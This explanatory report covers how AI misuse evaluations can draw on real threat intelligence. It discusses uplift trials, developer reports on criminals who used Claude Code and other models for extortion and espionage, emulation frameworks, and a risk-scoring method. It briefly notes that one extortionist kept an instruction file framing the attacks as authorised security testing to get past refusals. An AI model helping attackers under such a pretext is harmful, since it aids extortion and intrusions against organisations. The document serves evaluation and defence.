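# Grounding AI misuse evaluations in the observed behaviour of attackers

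## What misuse evaluations measure and where their scenarios come from

A misuse evaluation tests how much an AI model could help someone cause deliberate harm, for example by breaking into a computer network, making a weapon or defrauding strangers. AI companies and government institutes run these tests, often before a model's release, and use the results to decide what safeguards the model needs. Every evaluation is based on a scenario in which someone uses the model to attack a particular target by a particular method. Evaluators can base the scenario on experts' judgement of what an attacker might do, or on records of what criminals and states have already done with AI.

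The two starting points produce very different kinds of evidence. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the research organisation RAND gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges on behalf of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Only half the participants could use leading AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI access made little measurable difference to whether people completed any of three full attacks. Most of the estimated gains were statistically insignificant, and nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

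A few weeks before that trial began, the AI company Anthropic published its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which described a user the company had banned, tracked as GTG-2002. According to the report, the user ran an extortion campaign that may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, government bodies and emergency services. The user ran it with Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands by itself. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped extract passwords from the networks it entered and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. Later it sorted the stolen files, used the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes for $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

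RAND's trial had a control group, but its participants attacked practice systems under exam conditions. Anthropic's investigators studied GTG-2002, a real criminal with real victims, but they had no control group, so nobody knows what GTG-2002 would have managed that month without Claude.

### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from computer security. A threat actor is a person or group, state or criminal, that prepares or carries out attacks. Threat intelligence is evidence that investigators gather about who attacks, how, and with what result. The observed record of misuse is the part of this evidence that concerns AI, including both published and internal cases. An elicited scenario is an attack that experts describe, sometimes with probabilities, rather than one taken from a recorded case.

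An attack chain is the sequence of stages from choosing a target to achieving the attack's aim. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages: reconnaissance, preparing a weapon, delivering it, exploiting a weakness, installing software, controlling that software remotely, and acting on the objective. Security analysts call the individual methods an attacker uses within these stages "techniques".

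MITRE ATT&CK is the standard public catalogue of these methods. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, released it in 2015 with 96 techniques grouped under nine tactics. A tactic is a short-term goal, such as gaining access to a network or stealing credentials. The current version for company networks lists 227 techniques under 15 tactics, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). According to Strom, Applebaum and colleagues' *MITRE ATT&CK* (2018), the catalogue draws its entries largely from public reports of real intrusions, so that it stays close to what defenders are likely to meet. It also includes published research by professional testers, because attackers have been known to adopt it.

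Uplift is the gain in speed, scale or success that an AI model gives an attacker over a baseline, which is what the same attacker could do with the tools available without that model. Evaluators have to choose a baseline that fits their question. RAND's control group had no AI at all, which suits a question about AI in general. A criminal deciding whether to switch to a newly released model already has search engines, public hacking software and last year's models, so that release may provide much less uplift than AI as a whole.

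### The main kinds of test

The easiest evaluations to run are knowledge questions, which measure whether a model can supply facts that an attacker would need. They provide little evidence about whether anyone could act on the answers.

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model, or a person using it, must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof.

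Some evaluations use simulated networks, known as ranges, to test whether a model can carry out an attack with many steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two: a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both. Newer models got further, as did models given more computing power. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved results by up to 59%. A range score therefore depends on how much computing power the evaluator was willing to pay for, and a well-funded attacker may pay for more.

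Trials with human participants, such as RAND's, come closest to measuring uplift directly because they compare people who have the model with people who do not. In biology, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who had none, human experts, and the models working alone. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), 40 participants spent eight hours on an open-ended attack against a test network rather than on puzzles, some with an AI agent and some without. The agent alone never gained a foothold on an internal machine, so testing only the agent would have missed whatever it and a person could do together.

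According to an article from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, 85.6% of evaluations look only at model capabilities, while 5.3% examine how people interact with the system. The article recommends adding intelligence-led assessments of how malicious actors work.

### Attempts, success and the part that AI played

An evaluation can go wrong about what attackers attempt, about how far they succeed, and about how much of the success is due to AI. These are separate quantities, and a little arithmetic shows why it matters to keep them apart. Suppose that without a given model attackers make N₀ attempts a year, each with probability p₀ of success, and that with the model they make N₁ attempts with probability p₁. The number of additional successful attacks is then

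N₁p₁ − N₀p₀ = N₁(p₁ − p₀) + (N₁ − N₀)p₀.

The first term on the right counts attacks that succeed because the model made attackers better at them. The second counts successes, at the old rate, among attacks that happen only because the model reduced the resources an attack needs or made attacking more tempting. A human trial with a control group can estimate both success rates, p₀ and p₁, but not the numbers of attempts, N₀ and N₁.

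In a hypothetical case, attempts rise from 100 to 300 a year and the success rate rises from 2% to 4%, so successful attacks rise from 2 to 12. Even if a trial measured the two-percentage-point increase perfectly, an evaluator who assumed that attackers would still make 100 attempts a year would predict two additional successes instead of ten.

Results from RAND's challenges can both understate and overstate what novices can do with AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) repeated the challenges from the earlier trial using Claude Code and models available in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, on simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge. An estimate of novices' success in spring 2026 based on the earlier trial would therefore have been far too low.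 But the practice systems had no defenders to notice the intrusion, cut the connection or change a password, so the new result probably overstates what the same novice could do to a well-defended company. Sperisen and colleagues draw the same conclusion and call for tests with active defenders.

Aguirre and colleagues report that half of the RAND participants with AI access met refusals, and that 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. GTG-2002 had prepared for refusals with a standing instruction file that presented the work as authorised security testing. A participant who has one day has less reason to learn how to get around refusals than a criminal who expects to use the same methods for months, which may also make measured success lower than real success.

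A misuse evaluation can measure hacking skill well and still be wrong if its scenarios leave out what attackers attempt. A capture-the-flag puzzle ends when the flag is found, but GTG-2002 kept using Claude after breaking in, to read stolen financial records and set extortion demands. An evaluator who counted only break-ins would miss a large part of what this attacker wanted from AI.

Investigators have the most trouble judging how much AI contributed to an attack's success, because they see only what the attacker did with the model and have to guess at the rest. The same 2025 report covers a seller of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) reports that the seller offered packages for $400 to $1,200 on criminal forums, and that Anthropic judged them unable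 to build the core components without Claude. That is a reasonable conclusion about a user who keeps asking for help with the basics, but nobody observed what the seller would have done without Claude. They might have bought the code, hired a programmer or used a rival model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes the comparison more explicit. It defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth separately. The company also warns that its published cases are the most notable and do not represent typical misuse. Averaging over them would overstate how skilled and ambitious attackers are.

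### Testing against known attackers

Security professionals based tests on attackers' recorded behaviour long before AI misuse was a concern. Strom and colleagues distinguish adversary emulation from red teaming. In emulation, testers use threat intelligence about a specific group to imitate how it operates. They define red teaming as adopting an attacker's mindset, without using known threat intelligence, and trying to reach a goal undetected. ATT&CK grew out of emulation exercises that MITRE began running in 2010 in a monitored part of its own network. One team imitated real groups, another tried to catch it, and both needed a common list of what real groups did.

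Financial regulators turned the practice into a formal procedure. The Bank of England and its fellow regulators have used the CBEST scheme since 2014. Under the Bank of England's guide, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a bank hires one independent firm to profile the threat actors that could reasonably be expected to target it, support each profile with evidence, and write attack scenarios from the profiles. A penetration-testing firm, whose staff break into systems with permission, then carries out the scenarios. The guide describes a "golden thread" that links each test to a threat against the bank's activities and to the possible effect on the wider economy.

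The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks followed in 2018 with a similar framework, TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act now requires selected financial institutions to undergo threat-led penetration tests at least every three years, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). The testers work on live systems, and the institution's own defenders do not know a test is under way. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) tells scenario writers to concentrate on "what is realistic rather than theoretically possible".

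TIBER-EU tests can only partly imitate real attackers, who may prepare for months and ignore the law. The firms that gather intelligence for a test have limited time and resources and must act legally. The framework therefore permits "leg-ups", such as a working account or a description of an internal system, which give testers access or information that a patient criminal would eventually have obtained. Misuse evaluators face the same gap when they give a participant eight hours to do what a gang does over several months.

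The method has to be adapted for AI, though. A bank's test measures whether one institution can withstand a given attacker, so its designers only need to know how that attacker behaves. A misuse evaluation measures how much a tool helps attackers in general. This requires knowing both what attackers do with AI and what the same people would do without it, and ordinary threat intelligence rarely covers the second part.

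A scenario can use ATT&CK's vocabulary without being drawn from an observed attack. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, uses eight hacking tasks across five ATT&CK tactics to reflect what a low-skilled attacker might realistically attempt. The tactics come from real intrusions, but the view of what such an attacker might attempt is a judgement. Google DeepMind's framework is based more closely on observed behaviour. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), uses attack chains chosen after an analysis of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

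### Planning for capabilities

The US Department of Defense argued against tying preparations to known enemies in 2001, when its Quadrennial Defense Review proposed planning around how an adversary might fight and giving less weight to who the adversary might be. Enemies change, so a planner who prepares only for familiar ones will be unprepared for new ones. TIBER-EU allows for this by letting one of a test's three scenarios be a "scenario-X", which can use methods that nobody has yet seen but that the intelligence provider expects.

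The argument has particular force for AI because the tools change faster than investigators can write up cases, and a model that has not been released has no record of misuse. The catalogues lag too. In June 2026, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) pointed out that ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next, although this set the most dangerous users apart. MITRE added AI-focused techniques in October. The record of attacks in general is also incomplete because, as Strom and colleagues note, victims and investigators never make the vast majority of discovered incidents public.

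Capability planning has its own drawback because the list of conceivable attacks is endless. An evaluator who tests for all of them will spend much of the budget on methods that real attackers avoid because they are difficult or not worth the trouble. A catalogue like ATT&CK avoids filling up with such methods because it is tied to real incidents, but Strom and colleagues warn that no defender should expect to cover every technique even there.

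The weight each approach deserves depends on how many cases have already occurred and how bad a first case would be. Cases of extortion and fraud are plentiful, so evaluators have little excuse for ignoring them. Biological weapons are the hard case. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing such weapons. The companies acted on what their models might be able to do, without waiting for threat intelligence that would exist only after someone had tried to develop a weapon.

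## Collecting and grading reports of real misuse

Four kinds of investigator produce most of the record of AI misuse. AI developers examine accounts on their own services, incident responders work inside networks that attackers have broken into, malware analysts take malicious programs apart, and police and prosecutors build cases against suspects. Each group counts different things, so an evaluator cannot add their figures together. A developer's 30 banned accounts, a responder's 12 breaches and a court's single conviction could all involve the same gang.

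AI developers publish the most detail about real misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm, from hacking to biological misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) focuses on scams and influence campaigns. The February issue of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, deals mostly with state-backed hackers and malware.

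| Source | Unit counted | Period | How a case gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Operations, each with a tracking number | December 2025 to August 2026 | Anthropic picks the most notable and novel |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Clusters of banned accounts behind one operation | Latest disruptions as of February 2026 | OpenAI picks cases that illustrate attackers' methods |
| Google, February 2026 | Attack groups and malware families | Last quarter of 2025 | Google picks highlights from its investigations |
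| Incident responders | Breaches | Date of the intrusion | A victim notices and asks for help |
| Malware analysts | Samples, grouped into families | Date someone first collects a sample | A file reaches a scanner or researcher |
| Police and courts | Complaints, suspects or charges | Often long after the crime | A victim complains or police identify a suspect |

None of these selection rules produces a random sample. Even a large collection can be selected by a narrow rule. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, for example, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) kept only the banned accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail to classify. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

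### What a developer can see

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company's team investigates misuse. A case begins with an alert from detection software, a referral from the staff who enforce the company's rules, a tip from a partner or public reporting. Investigators read the activity to learn what the user was doing and how, and they identify the user if the evidence allows. They then ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the company's safeguards and, when relevant, share the findings with governments and other companies.

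Attribution often depends on small clues. OpenAI placed one group of users in mainland China because they wrote in simplified Chinese characters and worked mainland business hours, although they claimed to represent a Hong Kong consultancy. One user in a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

A developer's main advantage is that it can read the prompts, including those that failed. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without its help in planning. An investigator who found only the finished campaign would not have known about the refusal. The episode gives evaluators evidence of what this attacker wanted and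 of how little the refusal hindered them.

The developer usually cannot see what happens to an operation after the user copies the model's answer elsewhere. In the Cambodian romance scam, the scammers' own messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Google has sometimes been able to follow a user further. It saw a group it calls UNC6418 use its Gemini model to look for particular people's email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards send phishing messages to all the same accounts. The link was weaker for Temp.HEX, a Chinese group that used Gemini to research individuals in Pakistan and later attacked similar targets there. Google did not see the group attack the people it had researched.

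A serious operation may involve a model but owe little to it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated a Russian campaign in Latin America Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it. Local employees who did not know they worked for Russians produced much of what the campaign published, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. An evaluator who took the Category 5 rating as a measure of AI's contribution would greatly overstate that contribution.

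The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. The May issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Chinese group that used relay software to pool accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would see only part of that group's work, spread over many apparent customers. Attackers can also appear to be a legitimate customer. Anthropic found criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion gang using a key stolen from a victim, which gave them access to its AI service for about three weeks.

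### Evidence from victims, malware and the police

Incident responders can often establish whether an attack worked and what the victim lost, which a developer cannot, because they have server logs, leftover files and the victim's cooperation. They rarely have the attacker's conversations with a chatbot, so they may find no trace of AI even if it played a large part. When they do find evidence of AI use, it tends to be because the attacker ran AI tools on the machines they broke into. CyberInsider describes an intrusion from the second quarter of 2026 in which an attacker took over an organisation's cloud systems and combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instructions for AI agents. The attacker built and launched a large credential-theft operation in under six hours.

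Microsoft's investigators also tend to investigate attacks from the victim's side, because so many targets use the company's software. In July 2026 they published a report on CaptiveCrunch, their name for a method of stealing data and delivering malware. Anthropic matched the method to a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, which had used Claude throughout its operations. The group had tampered with hotel guest Wi-Fi so that guests' traffic went to its own servers. Anthropic could describe how the group used AI, while Microsoft had separately documented the attack method.

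Malware analysis gives direct evidence of misuse when a program contacts a model as it runs. Google identified two such malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, in November 2025, and anyone with a sample can find the model request in the code. HONESTCUE, which Google first observed in September 2025, asks Gemini to write part of its code while it runs. Its built-in prompt looks harmless out of context, so a developer checking prompts alone would probably have let it through. A single account had uploaded many slightly different versions of HONESTCUE to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, which suggested to Google that one person or a small group was still testing an idea.

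In other malware, analysts have to infer AI use from the way the code looks. A program called LONGSTREAM, which Google links to Russian attacks on Ukrainian organisations, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times for no useful purpose. Google thinks the attackers probably used a model to write this padding so that the program would look harmless. That is a reasonable guess, but programmers padded malware with junk code long before language models existed.

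Police and court records take longer to appear and are fewer, but investigators can seize devices, trace payments and question suspects. After a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police released questions about explosives that he had asked ChatGPT. A developer might have had the same questions on record without knowing that an attack would follow. Court records cover only suspects whom police identify, so they probably overrepresent careless offenders and countries whose police cooperate.

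### Four questions to ask of each report

An evaluator can make such different reports comparable by asking the same four questions of each case and recording the answers separately.

1. Did anyone observe the AI use? Prompts, account logs and malware that contacts a model count as direct observation. Conclusions drawn from coding style or from the speed of an attack are inferences. Some claims have no stated basis at all.
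2. Did the attacker launch the attack? Researching a target, building a tool and using it on a victim are different stages, and a case should go down at the furthest stage for which there is evidence.
3. Did anyone confirm harm? A victim, a payment record or stolen data can confirm it. An attacker's boast to a customer or a boss only counts as a claim.
4. Is there outside corroboration? The best kind comes from someone with separate evidence. An outsider who has reviewed the publisher's evidence provides weaker support, and a news story repeating the publisher's announcement provides none.

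Combining the answers into one score would hide what each case is useful for. An attack that a developer blocked at the planning stage helps to show what attackers attempt, and can inform the choice of scenarios. It should not go into an estimate of how often attacks succeed, which requires launched attacks with known outcomes, including failures. A confirmed breach is good evidence about harm, but if the use of AI is only inferred, it is poor evidence about AI's role.

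The evaluator should also note which model the attacker used and when the activity took place, since the tools may have changed by the time a report appears.

### Grading Google's zero-day case

On 11 May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Criminals were planning together to use this one against many targets at once. Their script bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems over the web, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password.

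Google concluded with "high confidence" that the attacker had used a model to find the flaw and turn it into a working exploit. It inferred this from the script, which contained long explanatory notes of the kind found in tutorials, a tidy textbook layout, detailed help menus and an invented severity score for the flaw.

The evidence that AI was used to write the script is stronger than the evidence that it was used to find the flaw. A criminal who found the flaw by hand and then asked a chatbot to write the script would have left much the same traces. Google's argument that AI found the flaw relies on the kind of flaw involved. The tool's programmer had written in an exception that contradicted the login rules. Conventional scanners look for crashes and unsafe handling of data and tend to miss such contradictions, whereas language models are good at spotting them. This makes AI discovery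 plausible, but the script does not establish it.

Google did not believe the attacker had used Gemini. It also told Bloomberg that it did not think Anthropic's Mythos was responsible, according to eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*. Unless evaluators know which model the attacker used, they cannot check whether its pre-release tests predicted this use.

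Nobody has reported that the criminals launched the mass attack or that it harmed anyone. Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw and wrote only that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use.

Google's findings have some outside support from Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency. He reviewed them before publication and called the coding clues "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene", according to an article carried by traeai. But Joyce was judging Google's evidence and had not collected his own. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said the company had further indicators of AI use but declined to discuss them. In *‘It’s here’*, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Google also gave few details about the attackers or their target.

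The case became more definite as others retold it. OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, says that Google detected and stopped the attack, and classes the case as an incident in which AI use had "directly led to a harmful event". Grading should start from the original report, because an evaluator counting entries in that database would record a harmful attack where Google had described a plan.

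The table sets the case beside three others.

| Case | AI use | Attack | Harm | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploit (Google) | Inferred from code | Planned | None reported | One outside expert reviewed Google's evidence |
| HONESTCUE malware (Google) | Observed in the program | Apparently still in testing | None reported | Other analysts can inspect samples |
| GTG-20006 espionage (Anthropic) | Observed in Claude activity | Launched | Theft of mail from at least eight organisations | Microsoft reported one of the methods |
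| Fake law firms that defraud scam victims (OpenAI) | Observed in ChatGPT activity | Launched | Scammers' messages suggest losses of thousands of dollars per victim | FBI and an impersonated law firm issued warnings |

The zero-day received the most attention of the four and has the weakest evidence of AI use. It belongs in the record as a sign that criminals are trying to exploit unknown flaws with AI's help, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

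### Commercial interests and shared evidence

The companies that publish most of these reports also have products to sell. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the company's November 2026 findings and offers its AI Threat Defense product as the answer to them. WDBO noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published its September report.

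These interests push in different directions. A security vendor benefits when threats look new and severe. An AI developer wants to appear vigilant but would rather not make its best model look dangerous. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and pointed to the safeguards on Mythos. The safeguards may well have worked, but few attackers may have had access to the models, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

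Evaluators should give more weight to findings that are inconvenient for the publisher. Google wrote in February that it had not yet seen state-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI, a finding that does little to help sell new defences. Broad claims deserve less weight when no case supports them. The title of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* comes from a remark by Hultquist. He may be right, but the remark doesn't describe a case that an evaluator could grade.

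Companies also share evidence with each other, and they need to, because OpenAI has found attackers using different companies' models at different stages of one operation. But sharing can make corroboration look stronger than it is. Guru and colleagues gave some of their results to Verizon for its 2026 report on data breaches, so matching figures in the two publications come from one source. Before counting a second report as corroboration, an evaluator should check that its publisher had its own evidence from logs, victims or malware samples.

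### What incident-reporting laws could add

The developers' reports described so far are all voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines these incidents in a very similar way and gives developers 72 hours to report them.

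Very little misuse by users meets California's definition. Three of its four categories cover stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer. Misuse falls mainly under the fourth, harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

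The extortion campaign by GTG-2002 would fall far short. If all 17 organisations had paid the highest ransom demanded, the total would have been $8.5 million, and a person was directing the work. The zero-day case would not qualify either, because nobody has reported any harm. A case in which a developer banned a user for seeking help with a biological weapon, before the user had built anything, would also not qualify, although evaluators of biological risk most lack reports of such attempts.

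The laws could still make a company report a very severe case it would have preferred to keep quiet, but researchers outside government would learn little about how it happened. California exempts the incident reports from its public records law, and the annual summaries due from 2027 will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Evaluators could learn from the summaries that an incident had occurred, but probably not which techniques the attacker used or what the model contributed.

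## Turning cases into counts of techniques and levels of risk

An evaluator who wants to know what attackers most often use AI for needs many cases recorded in the same form. Guru and colleagues built a dataset like this from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They translated each user's activity into techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue and gave each account a risk score.

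### From a case summary to coded data

The coding took four steps.

1. Anthropic's automated safeguards or its threat investigators identified an account, and the company banned it.
2. The team produced a summary of what the user had done.
3. The team extracted each tactic and technique described in the summary.
4. The team matched each one to an entry in version 18 of ATT&CK, the current version at the time.

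GTG-2002, the extortionist in Anthropic's 2025 report, is a good case for practising. The table shows one plausible way to code four of this user's actions with Claude Code.

| Activity | Technique | Tactic | What the coder has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses | Active Scanning | Reconnaissance | Whether to record the narrower variant, Vulnerability Scanning |
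| Extracting passwords from a network | OS Credential Dumping | Credential Access | Whether the passwords came from the operating system or from ordinary files, which have a separate entry |
| Disguising malicious programs as Microsoft tools | Masquerading | Defense Evasion | Whether writing the disguise is enough, or the attacker must also have used it |
| Setting ransom demands and writing ransom notes | Financial Theft | Impact | What to do about the study of victims' finances, which has no obvious entry |

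A short summary may not contain the answers, and a coder who has only the summary will have to guess.

Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics in version 18 of ATT&CK and 482 techniques, including the narrower sub-techniques into which ATT&CK divides many of them. The median account used AI for 16 techniques. The mean number of observations per account is close to that, at 16.7, so an observation is probably one technique recorded once for one account, however often the user came back to it. If so, a user who asked for one phishing email and a user who asked for ten thousand would have the same entry.

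### What the accounts used AI for

Most users wanted help preparing an attack and hiding it. Far fewer used AI for lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised machine to others on the same network.

| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Any method of avoiding defences | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
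| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a running program | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Some techniques that are standard in ordinary intrusions were also uncommon, including tampering with cloud services and attacks on the directory systems that manage a company's user accounts.

These percentages depend on whether one counts accounts or observations. Lateral movement appears in 6.5% of accounts but makes up only 0.7% of observations, because most accounts have many other observations. An evaluator who wants to know how many attackers use AI in a given way needs the share of accounts.

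The 6.5% figure (54 accounts) is also a poor measure of how useful AI is for lateral movement. Only an attacker who is already inside a network can attempt it, and nobody knows how many of the 832 got that far. If 100 did, more than half of those who could have used AI for lateral movement did so. Anthropic may also have lowered the figure by banning some accounts while their owners were still writing malware.

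The most common techniques changed little over the year, and the median was 16 in both halves. Attackers shifted modestly towards work inside networks. Use of AI to find accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while capability development (mostly malware writing) fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues call their score the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It runs from 0 to 100 and has three components.

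- **Threat (0–35 points)** depends on how clear the user's intent is, how skilled they seem, what threat intelligence exists about them and how they try to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from the user's prompts and use of tools.
- **Vulnerability (0–35 points)** depends on how far the model could enable the harm and which interface the user chose. Coding agents and direct programming access score highest because they can automate actions.
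- **Impact (0–30 points)** depends on the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement. Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful activity, supply part of this score, and investigators supply the rest.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack missing one of these components will fail. Guru and colleagues add the components instead because they want to know which cases most deserve defenders' attention, even when one component is absent or unclear. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user with no harmful intent accidentally produces an exploit that spreads by itself. In the other, a user deliberately builds working malware, but there is no sign of a victim yet. Multiplication would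 give both cases a zero, although a developer would want to know about them.

The additive and multiplicative rules can rank the same cases in opposite orders. If the component scores are T, V and I, the additive score is T + V + I, and a multiplicative score on the same scale is 100 × (T/35) × (V/35) × (I/30). The points below are invented.

| Account | T | V | I | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
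| Skilled criminal builds malware, no known victim | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Novice accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit | 0 | 32 | 20 | 52 | 0 |
| Petty criminal does some harm with some help | 14 | 14 | 12 | 40 | 6.4 |

Addition ranks the skilled criminal first, the novice second and the petty criminal last, while multiplication ranks the petty criminal first and ties the other two at zero. An investigator deciding which account to open first should probably prefer addition. But addition would mislead an evaluator estimating how much harm to expect, because it ranks the novice above the petty criminal, who has hurt someone. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

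In practice, the skilled criminal would probably get some impact points, since ARiES counts potential consequences as well as actual ones. A planned attack and a completed one can therefore get the same score, so ARiES cannot replace a separate record of confirmed harm.

ARiES does not measure uplift either. Guru and colleagues describe high-scoring users as those who get the most uplift from AI, but the score has no baseline for what users could do without it. Skill adds points, even though an expert may need the model less than a beginner. A capable group that would have succeeded without AI could therefore score very highly.

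Removing the skill grade left the top six accounts in the same order and barely changed the ranking of the rest (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean no change). This suggests that the skill grade wasn't driving the results, but it doesn't show that the remaining components measure danger correctly. Testing that would require comparing the scores with the harm each account went on to cause, which a developer seldom knows.

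### The rise in medium-risk accounts

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of this rise, but they also saw more users, including some with little skill, asking for help with live operations inside networks.

There were about 0.50 higher-scoring accounts for every low-scoring one in the first half and 1.28 in the second. If the real mix of attackers stayed the same, Anthropic must have become roughly two and a half times better at catching and documenting higher-scoring accounts, relative to low-scoring ones. That is a large improvement for six months, but possible for a company that was building new detection tools specifically for these users.

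Better detection could also have raised the scores of accounts that Anthropic would have caught anyway. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which includes an analysis of 793 of the accounts, lists the number of detection hits among the signals used in the risk ratings. A more sensitive detector will produce more hits from the same activity.

The phrase "medium risk or higher" also makes the change sound more alarming than it was. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts (at most seven) high or critical, so nearly all of the rise was from low to medium. If many accounts had been just below the boundary, a small increase in their scores could have moved many of them into medium. The average score in each half would be more informative than the share rated medium or higher.

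### What a count of techniques misses

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group that had Claude Code autonomously carry out most stages of its attacks. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It received the maximum ARiES score of 100 but used only 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

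Across the dataset, the number of techniques an account used has a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in the score. The number also varies little with skill. According to Anthropic, the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

A list of techniques leaves out how the attacker combined them. Two attackers might use the same 30 techniques. One might spend weeks copying a script for each from a chat window and running it by hand. The other might connect an agent to a set of hacking tools, give it a target and let it choose each step. Their lists would be identical, but the second attacker could go after many more victims at once.

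GTG-1002's perfect score is weak evidence that ARiES can pick out such attackers. Anthropic published the scoring method seven months after its report on the campaign, and the score depends partly on the judgements of investigators who already knew this was the most serious case they had seen. The weakness of technique counts is clear without the score, though, because the group carried out real intrusions and its technique profile was ordinary.

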